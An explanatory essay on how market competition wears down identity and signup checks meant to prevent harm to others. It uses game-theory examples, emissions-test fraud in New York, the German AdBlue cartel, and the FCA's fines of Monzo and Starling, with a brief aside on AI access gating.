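# How competition erodes onboarding friction intended as a safety barrier

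## What is onboarding friction, and what is it meant to stop?

Onboarding friction is any step, delay or demand for information that a person must get through before using a product or one of its features. Opening a bank account, for example, involves a form, a photograph of a passport and perhaps a day's wait. Buying a gun, activating a prepaid SIM card and joining a social network also involve some friction. Companies usually try to remove it because extra steps drive customers away. But governments, and sometimes the companies themselves, add it on purpose to stop dangerous people or at least identify them. These aims conflict when customers who dislike a step can switch to a competitor that doesn't require it.

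Most onboarding friction has nothing to do with danger. A newspaper's website may make new readers create an account before they can open an article so that the publisher can collect email addresses and sell subscriptions. Other friction protects people, as when a shop asks for proof of age before selling spray paint. That check benefits the owners of nearby walls rather than the buyer. *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*, a grid from the ASU Center for Problem-Oriented Policing of ways to make offences harder, riskier or less rewarding, includes limits on selling spray paint to juveniles, along with baggage screening and electronic access cards. Onboarding friction is a safety check if its stated purpose is to prevent harm to others, even if it doesn't achieve that purpose. Whether it does is often hard to determine.

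In *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, the legal scholars Frischmann and Benesch (2023) define friction broadly as resistance, valuable only as a means to some end. In *The Framework of Security-Enhancing Friction*, Distler, Lenzini and colleagues (2020) use the word more narrowly, for a momentary disturbance that does no lasting damage to the user's experience or trust. By their definition, a signup form so tedious that people leave is a failed attempt at friction. The broader definition is more useful here because competition puts pressure on exactly the steps that make people leave.

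Friction can protect the person who meets it or other people. Distler and colleagues mostly discuss the first kind, such as a password meter or a warning about a suspicious link. *Dark Patterns in Digital Finance* (Sinders and Klitgaard, 2026) counts two things as necessary friction in banking. One is multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, such as a code on the customer's phone. The other is know your customer (KYC), the duty to establish and verify who a customer is before or while serving them. The two have different prospects in a market because multi-factor authentication keeps thieves out of the customer's own account, while KYC largely protects people the customer will never meet. A customer who understands what multi-factor authentication does may put up with it, or even prefer a bank that has it.

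### Four jobs

Gun purchase checks in the United States mainly serve to exclude people on a list. According to the FBI's *National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS)*, its staff verify that the buyer has no criminal record and is not otherwise ineligible to own a firearm. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Background Checks for Firearm Transfers, 2021* reports that 1.7% of about 22.4 million applications were denied that year. Exclusion works only if the list is complete and the customer is the person on the identity card. It also misses people planning a first crime, because they are not yet on any list.

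A check can still deter such a person if they fear that someone could identify them later. Even a very simple check can do this, because the person only has to believe that they could be identified. The eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, the online text of the federal rule on opening accounts, includes a model notice that American banks may use. The notice tells customers that the law requires banks to identify everyone who opens an account, to help fight terrorist funding and money laundering. If a launderer reads it and leaves, the check has worked before anyone has looked at a document.

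Social media signup also relies mainly on deterrence, though it doesn't fit the category neatly. The platform texts a code to a phone number, which, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), is meant to confirm that a human is setting up the account. The code doesn't identify that person, so fear of being identified plays only a small part. Instead, it puts a price on each account, which matters little to someone who wants one account but more to someone who wants ten thousand. The price can be very low. In the year to July 2025, sellers of ready-made verifications charged an average of 26 cents for an American one, so ten thousand would cost $2,600 at that rate.

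SIM registration and bank KYC mainly leave a record for investigators. This is the official rationale for SIM registration. According to *Mandatory 'real name' registration by prepaid SIM card users*, published by the mobile operators' trade body, GSMA, the main justification is that police can find a named person behind every connection. Such a record is useful even when the customer is not on a blacklist.

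Bank KYC belongs in the same class less obviously, since banks also compare customers with lists of known or suspected terrorists, and the US rule requires them to have procedures for refusing and closing accounts. But the rule's timing requirements do more to help someone trace a customer later than to prevent that customer from opening an account. A bank must generally collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number before it opens an account, but it may verify them and check the terrorist lists within a "reasonable" time afterwards. It must keep the identifying information for five years after the account closes.

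None of the four cases depends mainly on delaying an impulsive act, though gun purchases come closest. Sunstein (2019), in *Sludge and Ordeals*, uses the economist Richard Thaler's word "sludge" for paperwork and other friction that stands between people and what they want. He thinks some sludge might make sense before a gun purchase, partly to promote deliberation, and defends waiting periods for marriage and divorce on similar grounds. He cites a study by Dainn Wie and Hyoungjong Kim (2015) of a compulsory cooling-off period for divorce in Korea. The period had no significant effect where the cause was dishonesty or abuse, but couples who gave personality differences or financial distress as the cause did respond to it.

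A waiting period stops hasty buyers but not determined ones. Its one advantage over other kinds of onboarding friction is that the seller doesn't need to know who the customer is. A forged passport can get a buyer past an exclusion list and leave investigators with a false name, but it can't shorten a three-day wait.

### Two errors

A check that sorts people will turn away some honest users and admit some dangerous ones. Making it stricter usually keeps out more dangerous users but also turns away more honest ones. *Optimal Sludge* (Sunstein and Gosset, 2020) examines this trade-off in public benefits, where paperwork screens out ineligible applicants but also eligible ones who find it too burdensome. It argues that the right balance depends largely on how many people each error affects. In its pilot survey, an overwhelming majority would let some ineligible people receive benefits in order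 to reach eligible ones, unless the number of ineligible recipients was very high.

For a safety check a head count is not enough, because the two errors differ so much in what each one costs. A child who wrongly gets a free school lunch costs the public a lunch. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million people start to sign up for a service and 100 of them are dangerous. An identity check stops 80 of the 100 and loses 5% of everyone else, or about 50,000 people. If each lost customer was worth $20 to the company, the check costs it $1 million, which is $12,500 for every dangerous person it stops. That is a bargain if a typical dangerous user would have done $100,000 of damage, and a waste if the damage would have been $500. (The sum leaves out what the 50,000 honest people lose by going without the service, which for a bank account could be a lot.)

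A company can measure abandonment, meaning that people give up a signup or purchase because of the steps it requires, almost immediately. The records of any online form show how many people reached the passport page and how many finished it. A dangerous customer who gets through looks like any other customer, and may well pay fees like one. The harm comes later, often to a stranger who has no dealings with the company, and somebody then has to trace it to an account and connect that account with a weak check. Some companies do bear part of the harm. Banks, for example, absorb some fraud losses themselves, and regulators fine them.

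The figures are even more misleading when the check deters criminals. A criminal who gives up at the passport page counts as an abandoned signup, just like an honest customer who lost patience. Unless the company can tell them apart some other way, its data will record part of the check's benefit as lost business.

Nor are all the honest people who drop out merely impatient. Some do not have the documents. Sunstein cites estimates that about 11% of Americans, and about 25% of African Americans, lack a state-issued photo identification, and GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs* warns that registration can shut out refugees and other vulnerable people for the same reason. (The GSMA speaks for companies that have to carry out the registration, so it has its own reasons to dislike the policy.)

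People who study friction disagree about how much weight to give each error. Sunstein concludes that most defences of sludge are "far more attractive in principle than in practice". Frischmann and Benesch think the drive to eliminate friction has hidden social harms and want regulators to put some back. Much of this disagreement comes from their examples. Sunstein mostly looks at people whom paperwork cuts off from benefits they are entitled to, while Frischmann and Benesch mostly look at digital services whose speed harms society at large. Safety checks raise both concerns, and neither position settles a particular case without figures for that case.

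### Four ways a check can fail

A check fails most visibly under competition when someone drops it. Governments also drop checks, though not always because of rivals. Mexico enacted a SIM registration law in 2009 and repealed it three years later, after the law had failed to help prevent or investigate crime, according to Privacy International's *SIM Card Registration*. A company that quietly removes a voluntary step from its signup page attracts less notice than a legislature that repeals a law.

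Dropping a check that the law requires is risky, so a company is more likely to keep the check in a form that no longer screens anyone out. Monzo, a British app-based bank, required new customers to have a UK postcode but let them give addresses such as "Buckingham Palace" and "10 Downing Street", according to the law firm note HSF Kramer's *AML Update* (2025). The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the bank £21.1 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) describes Monzo as one of several challengers that have increased competition in banking, but this does not establish that competition caused the lapse.

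Users can also avoid a working check by substitution, which means moving to another provider that does not apply it. Distler and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary newspaper site whose signup button becomes harder to find each time a new subscriber types a weak password, until people go to a similar site instead. The effect of losing users over a safety check depends heavily on who leaves. If they are mainly honest, the provider loses money and the public gains little. Losing mainly dangerous users improves the provider's own record, but the harm may happen through a rival instead.

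Substitution is easy to confuse with circumvention, in which a customer keeps using the same provider but avoids its check. Privacy International reports that compulsory registration in Pakistan gave rise to black markets in unregistered SIM cards. Even a monopoly would face circumvention, but a company competing for customers has less reason to look for it. If its staff know that customers have registered under false names and do nothing, circumvention has become nominal compliance.

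Lastly, a less visible control may replace the check. A payment company might ask fewer questions at signup and watch transactions more closely afterwards. To the customer this looks just like a weakened check, but less friction does not necessarily mean less safety, and the change may be an improvement. Sunstein's best example is the US programme that enrols children for free school meals by matching benefit records against school records. Families don't have to fill in a form, and few ineligible children are enrolled. Distler and colleagues make a similar point with a photograph of a speed bump that leaves a gap at the side for bicycles, so that it slows only the vehicles it is meant to slow.

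Whether a replacement is an improvement depends on what the old check was for. Monitoring can catch a pattern of suspicious payments that no passport would have revealed. But it is a poor substitute for an identity record if the account is in a false name and investigators have nobody to look for. It also intrudes on privacy in a way that a form does not, because the company learns about customers by watching them instead of asking. The same facts can support both readings. Monzo had concluded that a selfie check was more reliable than verifying addresses, so its managers could have described its weak address checks as a case of replacement.

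### Where AI comes in

The same structure appears in three parts of the AI industry. With API access, a customer's software uses an AI model over the internet while the model stays on the provider's computers, and the provider can ask who the customer is. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and run the trained parameters, though the download is sometimes gated and requires an account, an accepted licence or an approved request. With a permission prompt, the user must approve an AI agent's next action before the agent carries it out. Each puts a step between a user and a capability that could hurt someone else, and in each the user's annoyance is easier to measure than the harm avoided. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) argues that frictionless AI processes can too easily increase misuse, but it is an argument about design and doesn't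 measure how products with such steps fare against competitors that leave them out.

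## Why would competition wear down a safety check?

A monopolist that adds an identity check to its signup page loses only the customers who give up on signing up. A company with rivals can also lose customers to them, or win customers by dropping a check that its rivals still require.

### Two providers and one check

Two providers each get 1,000 applicants a day, and each applicant who signs up is worth $50. Of every 1,000, 100 dislike the check. If the other provider has no check, all 100 go there. If both providers check, 60 of the 100 submit to it and 40 give up. A provider's daily revenue then depends on what both of them do:

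| | Rival checks | Rival does not check |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider checks** | $48,000 | $45,000 |
| **Provider does not check** | $55,000 | $50,000 |

A provider that drops the check while its rival still has one gains $7,000 a day, because it keeps the 40 people who were giving up and takes 100 from the rival. If the rival has already dropped the check, the provider gains $5,000 a day by doing the same, because it stops losing 100 customers to the rival. A monopolist with 1,000 applicants a day would gain only $2,000 a day by dropping the check.

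Now suppose a law requires the check. Each provider's decision depends on the expected penalty for skipping it, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Both providers will check only if the expected penalty is at least $7,000 a day. Between $5,000 and $7,000, one checks and the other does not, because skipping the check is profitable only if the rival checks. Below $5,000, neither checks. A monopolist would comply from $2,000 upwards, so a penalty that would make a monopolist check can be too small to make either of two competitors check.

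With an expected penalty of $3,000, both providers would be better off if both checked, earning $48,000 each instead of the $47,000 left after the penalty if neither did. But a provider that checks alone earns $45,000, and one that skips the check alone earns $52,000, so each has a reason to skip it whatever the other does. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With no penalty, the providers face no dilemma because they earn more when neither checks, but the people whom the check would have protected lose out.

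Adding providers increases the temptation to stop checking. If ten providers all check and one stops, it keeps its own 1,000 applicants and takes 100 from each of the other nine. Its daily revenue rises from $48,000 to $95,000, so it would take an expected penalty of $47,000 a day to keep all ten checking.

A provider may also have its own reasons to check. Suppose that 10 of each 1,000 applicants are dangerous and that they are among the 40 who give up when both providers check. Checks at both providers then keep out all 20 dangerous applicants. If only one provider checks, its 10 move to the other, and the public is no safer than if neither had checked. The provider that checks may still make more money than it would without checking if dangerous customers cost it money, for example through fraud that it has to refund. Checking alone loses it $5,000 in revenue but avoids 10 dangerous customers,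 so if each would cost it more than $500, checking is profitable even without a law requiring it.

The threshold is lower when the rival checks too. A provider that drops its check then gains $7,000 but takes in all 20 dangerous customers, so keeping the check pays once each of them costs more than $350. Between $350 and $500, each provider does best by copying the other, so the market can end up with both checking or neither. Losses from dangerous customers discourage dropping the check more than a flat fine does, because the first provider to drop it receives its rival's dangerous customers as well as its own. This doesn't work if the harm falls on outsiders and the company never has to pay for it.

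The example assumes that everyone who dislikes the check knows which rival skips it and can switch without expense or effort, so the gain from dropping the check would be smaller where measured switching rates are low. It also leaves out customers who may prefer a provider that checks, as buyers on a marketplace may prefer verified sellers. It omits the money a provider saves by dropping the check, which adds to the gain, and the option of keeping the check but applying it loosely. Finally, the example holds fixed both prices and the penalty for breaking the rule when every other company does too. In real markets both can change, sometimes enough to reverse the result.

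### Emissions tests in New York

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) looked for loosely applied checks at garages that test car emissions in New York State. The incentives are similar to those at a signup step. A driver whose car keeps failing may have to pay for repairs or get rid of it. Private businesses, mostly repair shops, carry out the test, and a wrong pass harms other people, who breathe the exhaust. The researchers obtained the records of 28,001,355 tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010.

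The tests relied on the car's onboard computer, which stores a fault code when it detects a problem with the emissions controls. A mechanic can erase the codes shortly before the test, but this also resets several "readiness indicators", which show whether the car has run long enough since the erasure for the computer to find faults again. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two indicators still unset, while newer cars could have only one unset, so it was easier to pass the older cars fraudulently.

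A garage earned little from the test itself, which the state priced at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. It could earn more from the customer's repair business. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost more than $2,200 a year, and garages typically kept about half of such bills as gross margin. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same facility the following year, and garages with more competitors were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed.

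Bennett and colleagues measured competition by counting the other test facilities within 0.2 miles of each one, or roughly two city blocks. The average facility had 1.6 such rivals. They then compared pass rates, adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage, the year of the test and the neighbourhood. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points (0.07 without those adjustments). Only 7% of cars failed, so this means that for each additional rival, facilities passed roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The first rival seems to have had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising up to about the sixth.

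Garages in busy areas might pass more cars for other reasons, such as learning tricks from their neighbours. Three comparisons make that less likely:

- **Fleet garages.** The data included 442 facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or a university. They had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby.
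- **Older cars.** Competition raised pass rates for cars from before 2001, which were easier to cheat on, and had almost no effect on newer ones.
- **Luxury cars.** Their owners were less likely to switch garages, and competition did not raise their pass rates.

New garages responded most strongly to competition. With no rival nearby, they were slightly stricter than established garages, but their pass rates rose at least three times as fast with each additional rival. They had few loyal customers, they could not offer an introductory discount, and 40% of them closed within a year. This is a reason to watch newcomers in other markets, such as app-based banks.

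All this happened while the state was actively enforcing the rules. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. The researchers estimate that at least 39,000 more tests over the four years would have ended in failure if no garage had had a rival within 0.2 miles. Their pollution estimate is less reliable. They equate the extra pollution to that of a million extra cars, assuming each wrongly passed car pollutes 20 times as much as an average one, but 39,000 times 20 is only 780,000.

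Bennett and colleagues say that their results can't definitively establish cause, since garages choose where to open. Still, the fleet and older-car comparisons are hard to explain without competition. But nearby competitors may account for only a minority of the cheating. Earlier studies of an older tailpipe test, in California, Mexico and New York, estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. If cheating on the newer test was anywhere near as common, most of it would have happened even without another garage within two blocks. A garage with no neighbour that close still has competitors, though, because drivers can go a mile for an easier test. The study compares more local competition with less, so it probably understates the difference between competition and none.

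### Why fixed prices matter

A New York garage could not win customers by charging less for the test, so it had to compete on something else, and drivers mainly wanted a pass. The outcome might have been different if garages had been free to set their own prices. *The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) models suppliers who each choose a price and a standard of conduct. These suppliers care about profit and, to some degree, about the harm they do. Customers may prefer lax conduct, like the driver who wants a pass.

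In this model, tougher competition makes customers leave more readily, so a strict provider loses more of them. But it also pushes prices down, so each lost customer is worth less. In the two-provider example, a provider that drops the check while its rival keeps it gains 140 customers. At $50 each, they are worth $7,000. If price competition cut the value of a customer to $10, they would be worth $1,400, and an expected penalty of $2,000 would be enough to keep both providers checking.

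Under certain conditions the two effects cancel exactly. Prices must be free to move, the cost of good conduct must rise in proportion to sales, and suppliers must weigh the harm they do in the same proportion. The supplier's chosen standard, *a*, then satisfies

α*W*′(*a*) = *c*′(*a*) + φ′(*a*)

Here *W* is the benefit to society per unit sold, α is the weight the supplier gives that benefit, *c* is the supplier's cost per unit and φ is the nuisance to the customer, measured in money. The marks show the effect of a slightly higher standard. So the supplier raises its standard until the weighted benefit of a further rise equals the added cost to the supplier plus the added nuisance to the customer. The equation includes neither the number of rivals nor customers' readiness to switch.

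The cancellation fails if the price is fixed. Competition then makes each customer easier to lose but no less valuable, so standards fall as competition grows if customers prefer laxity, and rise if they prefer high standards. The theory also predicts worse conduct where the fixed price is higher. Bennett and colleagues compared garages on either side of the boundary between the $27 and $11 zones and found no clear difference in how they responded to competition. This is a weak test, though, because the $16 difference is small compared with a year of repair bills.

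Services that are free to join are more like the garages than like ordinary shops. A social network is already free, so it can't lower its price to keep a user who dislikes giving a phone number. A price war also doesn't reduce what each user is worth, since the money comes from advertising or later sales. The service could pay people to join or spend more on improving the product, and either would use up some of the profit on each user. If it does neither, the theory implies that competition should wear down a check faster on a free service than on one that charges.

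Even when suppliers can set their own prices, the result holds only for those that can afford their standards. A scrupulous company might have to charge less than its costs to keep customers who would prefer a laxer rival. Dewatripont and Tirole show that under intense competition for such customers, all suppliers end up near the standard of the least scrupulous one. In their model, a single for-profit newcomer is enough to lower the standards of a market of non-profits to its own.

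A company on thin margins also has little to lose from being caught. In *Competition and Misconduct*, Thanassoulis (2023) assumes that the penalty depends partly on the profits a company stands to forfeit. Where new competitors drive margins down, that penalty shrinks faster than the gain from misconduct, and misconduct increases. Where companies respond to new rivals by raising prices for a loyal group of customers, margins grow and misconduct falls. He doubts that competition and misconduct have any simple link, and cites two British scandals. Sellers pushed unsuitable payment protection insurance on borrowers in a market with thousands of firms, but there was also a major misconduct case over the LIBOR interest rate, which only 7 to 18 banks set.

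Thanassoulis also distinguishes between wrongs that provoke an immediate emotional reaction and wrongs that people reason about calmly. An emotional reaction deters misbehavior by a fixed amount, so small firms with small profits won't find misbehaving worthwhile. He conjectures that a request to take part in money laundering would provoke such a reaction. Removing a page from a signup form probably wouldn't, even if a money launderer later benefits, because the person who removes it never meets the launderer or the victim.

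### Shleifer's argument and its limits

Shleifer (2004) argued in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* that people often blame greed for conduct that competition has spread. His examples were child labour, bribery, very high executive pay, manipulation of company earnings and commercial ventures by universities. Suppose a factory owner is willing to give up some profit to avoid employing children. If a competitor hires children and lowers its prices because its costs have fallen, the owner must match those prices. An owner with no profit to spare then has to hire children too or close. Even an owner who can absorb the lower prices is poorer than before, and so less willing to give up profit to avoid child labour.

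Falling prices therefore make unethical behavior more likely in Shleifer's account, whereas Dewatripont and Tirole find that they limit the damage. The accounts differ because they make different assumptions about how owners respond to becoming poorer. Dewatripont and Tirole assume that suppliers give ethics the same weight at any level of profit, as long as they can cover their costs, while Shleifer treats ethics as something people buy less of when their income falls. Which assumption is more accurate probably depends on how close a company is to failing. A large, profitable bank can keep a costly identity check without worrying much about survival, but a startup with six months of cash may not feel that it can.

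Shleifer considered three remedies and found all of them weak. Customers might eventually reward decent companies, but those companies may not survive long enough to benefit. Campaigners can shame businesses that have profits to spare (he mentions Nike and the richest universities), but not those struggling to stay open. Governments can ban the conduct, though he expected them to often fail, especially where their enforcement powers are limited.

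Shleifer nevertheless thought that competition was likely to improve conduct in the long run, because it makes societies richer. He argued that richer societies are willing to pay more for ethical behaviour, both through their governments and as consumers. Growing richer also changes what people regard as ethical, and he expected, drawing on work by Benjamin Friedman, that this change would favour cooperation and inclusion over tribal loyalties.

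These reasons concern whole societies over decades, so they offer little help to a company deciding this year whether to keep a check that its rivals have dropped. Shleifer also argued from examples and reasoning and did not measure how far competition had spread any of the five practices. But he noted that conduct people condemn is not always harmful on balance. For instance, bribery may let a small business get around an unreasonable rule. Likewise, the public may gain when competition wears down a safety check whose burdens outweigh its benefits.

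### When rivals agree

A safeguard can also weaken when companies agree not to compete on it. Three German carmakers made such an agreement and used it to keep their AdBlue tanks small. AdBlue is a fluid that many diesel cars inject into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs, but its tank takes up boot space. The carmakers wanted drivers to refill the tank only at the annual service, so a smaller tank meant less fluid per mile and dirtier exhaust.

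Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated tank sizes and the distance between refills from June 2009 to October 2014, according to *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter from the European Commission's competition department. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen about €875 million (EU Reporter, *Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition in emission cleaning*). Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

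The Commission objected that the companies had avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required, but it did not find that they had broken the legal limits. BMW Group says in *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* that its tanks were always well above the agreed sizes and that the Commission recognised this.

In *Colluding against Environmental Regulation*, the economists Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2024) calculate that the tanks in their data averaged 16 litres and would have needed about 13 litres more to meet the emissions standard. Larger tanks would have cost the carmakers about €42 a litre, and car buyers would have paid €231 to avoid losing the boot space. Each company therefore already had a reason to fit small tanks, but it would have lost some customers to a rival that also fitted them. This leaves unexplained why a company would want its rivals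 to fit small tanks too.

Alé-Chilet and colleagues argue that breaking a rule together can be less risky for companies than breaking it alone. A regulator may hesitate to punish several large employers at once, and a scandal does less damage to each company's reputation when they share it. None of them is likely to report the others. A small tank also attracts less suspicion if every competitor has one. They estimate that acting together cut the three companies' expected penalties by at least €69 million to €345 million, depending on how the industry would have behaved otherwise.

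The same thing can happen to the two providers. Suppose the expected penalty is $8,000 a day for a provider that skips the check alone, but only $1,500 each if both skip it. Neither would drop the check alone, because it would earn $47,000 instead of $48,000. If they agree to drop it together, each earns $48,500. An agreement between competitors can save a check when the penalty is large enough and doesn't shrink if both skip it, but when the penalty does shrink, an agreement can remove a check that competition would have left in place.

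It is less certain that German cars would have been cleaner without the agreement. Alé-Chilet and colleagues consider two possibilities. In one, which they infer from the choices of carmakers outside the group, the whole industry would have met the standard. In the other, based on descriptive evidence from the case, the industry would have broken the standard anyway, and the agreement only let the three companies go further. Across both, they estimate that the harm from extra pollution exceeded the gains to carmakers and buyers by €1.57 billion to €5.57 billion. They judge the fine large enough to make up for this, but they give it as €2.7 billion, whereas the Commission announced €875 million, which is less than their lowest estimate of the loss.

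The carmakers went on competing for buyers in every other way, so the case doesn't show how a monopolist would have behaved. It does suggest that the content of an agreement matters. The competition department saw no reason to pursue some of the carmakers' other joint work, such as shared specifications for parts, because these set minimum requirements that each company could exceed. Companies that want to protect a safety check could perhaps agree on a minimum in the same way. They would still need somebody to enforce it, since each provider in the original example gains $7,000 a day by breaking the agreement while the other keeps it.

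## Did bank identity checks survive competition from app-based banks?

The law sets a minimum identity check and regulators enforce it, so banks don't have to agree on one among themselves. Competition from app-based banks has still weakened parts of it. The British app-based bank Monzo kept asking new customers for photo identification, but it dropped or neglected much of the checking that should accompany it, and fixed most of this only after the regulator intervened. Weaker evidence from studies of American banks suggests that competition and thin profits make banks more tolerant of dirty money in general.

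### What a bank has to do

American banks' duty to check customers' identities began with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which required financial institutions to run customer identification programmes, keep records of transactions and report suspicious activity (Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume, *The Weight of Compliance*, 2026). In 2016 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) added a rule on identifying the people who own or control a business customer (WilmerHale, *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection*, 2026). British banks follow the Money Laundering Regulations 2017.

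Suppose the owner of a carpet importer wants a bank account for her company. Under the British rules, as the FCA describes them, the bank works through four steps:

1. It finds out who she is and who else owns or controls the company.
2. It verifies those identities against something other than her word, such as a passport.
3. It asks what the company does and how it will use the account, including how much money it expects to move and how often.
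4. It decides how risky she is, and looks harder if the risk is high.

A bank might count a customer as high risk because she holds a prominent public office, deals with a high-risk country or makes unusually large payments. It might then ask where her wealth came from. The FCA's list of higher-risk situations also includes customers who are not physically present, which covers everyone who joins an app-based bank.

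Banks need the answers to questions about an account's purpose later, to recognize unusual payments, even though these questions may look like the easiest to drop. An £80,000 payment to Turkey is normal for a carpet importer but strange for a hairdresser, so the bank can't judge the payment without knowing what the customer does.

### Monzo's light signup

Monzo had about 250,000 customers in early 2017 and 5.8 million by February 2022. They joined through an app by sending a picture of an identity document and a video of their face. Until the second half of 2020, Monzo did not ask customers what they wanted the account for. The FCA gives three reasons for this light approach. Monzo assumed its products were ordinary and everyone would use them the same way. It also wanted people to join with minimal "friction". Finally, it had concluded from an internal review that it was collecting enough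 information, although the review relied partly on small samples and listed points that needed more work.

In December 2017 the FCA warned Monzo that it saw little evidence of the bank trying to understand its customers, and asked how Monzo could monitor their payments without knowing what to expect. Monzo's own compliance reports recorded the same problem in 2018 and 2019, in one case as a "regulatory breach". Monzo still hadn't started asking customers what payments to expect by August 2020, when the FCA restricted its business.

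The address check is harder to judge. Monzo compared each applicant's name, date of birth and address with credit reference agencies' records. In early 2019 (the FCA also gives late 2018), it stopped requiring applicants to pass because it had concluded that the check did not reliably indicate criminal tendencies. About 20% of its existing current account customers had failed the check, but the figure was 47% among customers it considered higher risk.

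Those figures can support arguments for and against requiring the check. A customer who failed was more than twice as likely as the average customer to be in the higher-risk group, so the check did carry some information. "Higher risk" was Monzo's own rating, though, and doesn't prove that anyone committed a crime. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 20 in every 1,000 applicants are higher risk. The check would then reject 200 people, only about nine of them higher risk, and let the other 11 higher-risk applicants through. A bank that required it would turn away about 190 acceptable customers, whom rivals would gladly take. Monzo could also have let people who failed the address check join after answering more questions.

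Monzo judged the address check only as a way to spot criminals, but an address can help the police find a customer even if it doesn't help predict crime.

The FCA accepted that dropping address checks did not breach the guidance of the time. It objected that Monzo's policy was to serve only people living in the UK, and that Monzo couldn't tell whether it was doing so without verifying addresses. Some customers gave PO boxes, foreign addresses with a UK postcode or Monzo's own business address. Others gave a British address and soon afterwards ordered a new card to another country. When Monzo had to report to the FCA in May 2020 how many of its customers were in the UK, it attached a note explaining why it doubted the figure.

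Competition is most visible in Monzo's marketing. For most of the period, Monzo advertised online, including on its website, that it did not verify addresses, presumably because it expected this to attract some customers. Many of them may have been honest people who had just moved or had no bills in their own name. But criminals could also see the advertising, and by the summer of 2020 Monzo was worried that the missing check had affected how many criminals it had accepted as customers. It brought address verification back in July 2020.

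Monzo also went without a fraud check that honest applicants would never have noticed. CIFAS, a British fraud prevention service, lets more than 250 member companies check people against a shared database of apparently fraudulent conduct. In August 2018 Monzo ran a random sample of 69,685 existing customers through it, and 8.72% matched, which CIFAS considered a high rate. Monzo's board did not approve joining until March 2020, 19 months later, according to the FCA. Monzo acknowledged that membership would have kept out accounts that later cost it money, so it had a commercial reason to join. It seems to have delayed because it was growing faster than its managers could keep up with, more than because it wanted to keep signup easy to compete with rivals.

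The match rate may also be a sign that some people joined Monzo because stricter companies had turned them away. Other CIFAS members had flagged the matched customers, but it is unclear how many were already in the database when they joined.

### Could monitoring replace the missing questions?

Monzo argued in its defence that customers' payments and connections to suspicious customers revealed criminals better than onboarding checks did. This may well be true.

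But Monzo's monitoring depended on customer information that Monzo had not collected. Its rules were based on the size, number and type of payments, and staff who didn't know a customer's job or plans couldn't easily tell whether a payment was out of character. The FCA also says that 45% of alerts in the first half of 2019 ended up as "undecided", and that Monzo's system didn't record which payment had set off an alert, so staff had to work it out. In August 2020 the FCA made Monzo appoint an outside reviewer, who looked at 30 alerts that staff had not escalated and disagreed with the outcome of 14. That sample is too small to give an error rate, but the result is poor, given that monitoring was supposed to make up for weaknesses in all the other controls.

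The same reviewer found 4,213 active customers who had joined more than once. Two customers whose earlier accounts had been closed over financial crime had rejoined with the rating "No Risk Identified". Monitoring is much less useful if a criminal can open another account after the bank closes the first, which identity checks are partly meant to prevent.

By mid-2020, Monzo was receiving a larger share of reported fraudulent payments than its share of UK current accounts, according to outside data in an internal Monzo document. This is the case's closest measure of harm, though the FCA doesn't say how large the gap was. In early 2022, Monzo finished a review of 217,000 customers and closed the accounts of 44,163, just under 1% of its customer base. The light checks probably let in more bad customers than other banks had, but as far as Monzo could tell, those customers were a small minority.

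### What the lapses cost Monzo

In August 2020, at the FCA's request, Monzo accepted a ban on opening accounts for high-risk customers. By the end of June 2022 it had opened 33,039 accounts in breach of the ban's terms, 26,325 of them for high-risk customers. The FCA treated the breaches as negligent or inadvertent. A law firm that Monzo hired blamed weak governance and found that some key employees hadn't known about the ban.

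The FCA based the fine on 15% of the revenue connected with the breaches, then raised it by 20% for aggravating factors such as the FCA's earlier warning. This came to £805,250 for breaking the ban. The FCA thought that was too little to deter anyone, partly because such breaches are hard to detect, so it added £10 million. With the penalty for the earlier failings added and a 30% discount for settling subtracted, the total was £21.1 million.

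Monzo's revenue was £355.6 million in the year to March 2023, so the fine was worth about three weeks of revenue. At about £48 of revenue per customer that year, a year's revenue from 440,000 customers would have covered the fine. Monzo added 1.6 million customers between February 2022 and March 2023. If easy signup caused much of its early growth, the fine may well have been smaller than the value of the extra customers. This is hard to establish because revenue is not profit, many people would have joined anyway, and the FCA did not identify any financial benefit that Monzo derived directly from the breaches.

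The ban lasted until February 2025, and Monzo also had to hire compliance staff and recheck existing customers, which could have cost more than the fine. Monzo still grew, and had more than 12 million customers by April 2025, almost five years after it brought address verification back. It may therefore have overestimated how many customers it would lose to the friction. But its later growth is hard to compare with its early years, because Monzo had become much better known and the FCA had told other app-based banks to fix their controls too.

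### Starling and the older banks

Starling, another British app-based bank, grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023. It too agreed not to open accounts for high-risk customers, and then opened more than 54,000 accounts for 49,000 of them between September 2021 and November 2023. The FCA fined it £28.96 million. Starling also discovered in January 2023 that its software had been comparing customers with only a fraction of the financial sanctions list since 2017. Customers don't see sanctions screening, so a bank gains no signups by doing it badly. Rapid growth explains this failure better than pressure to reduce friction does, as with Monzo's delay over the fraud database.

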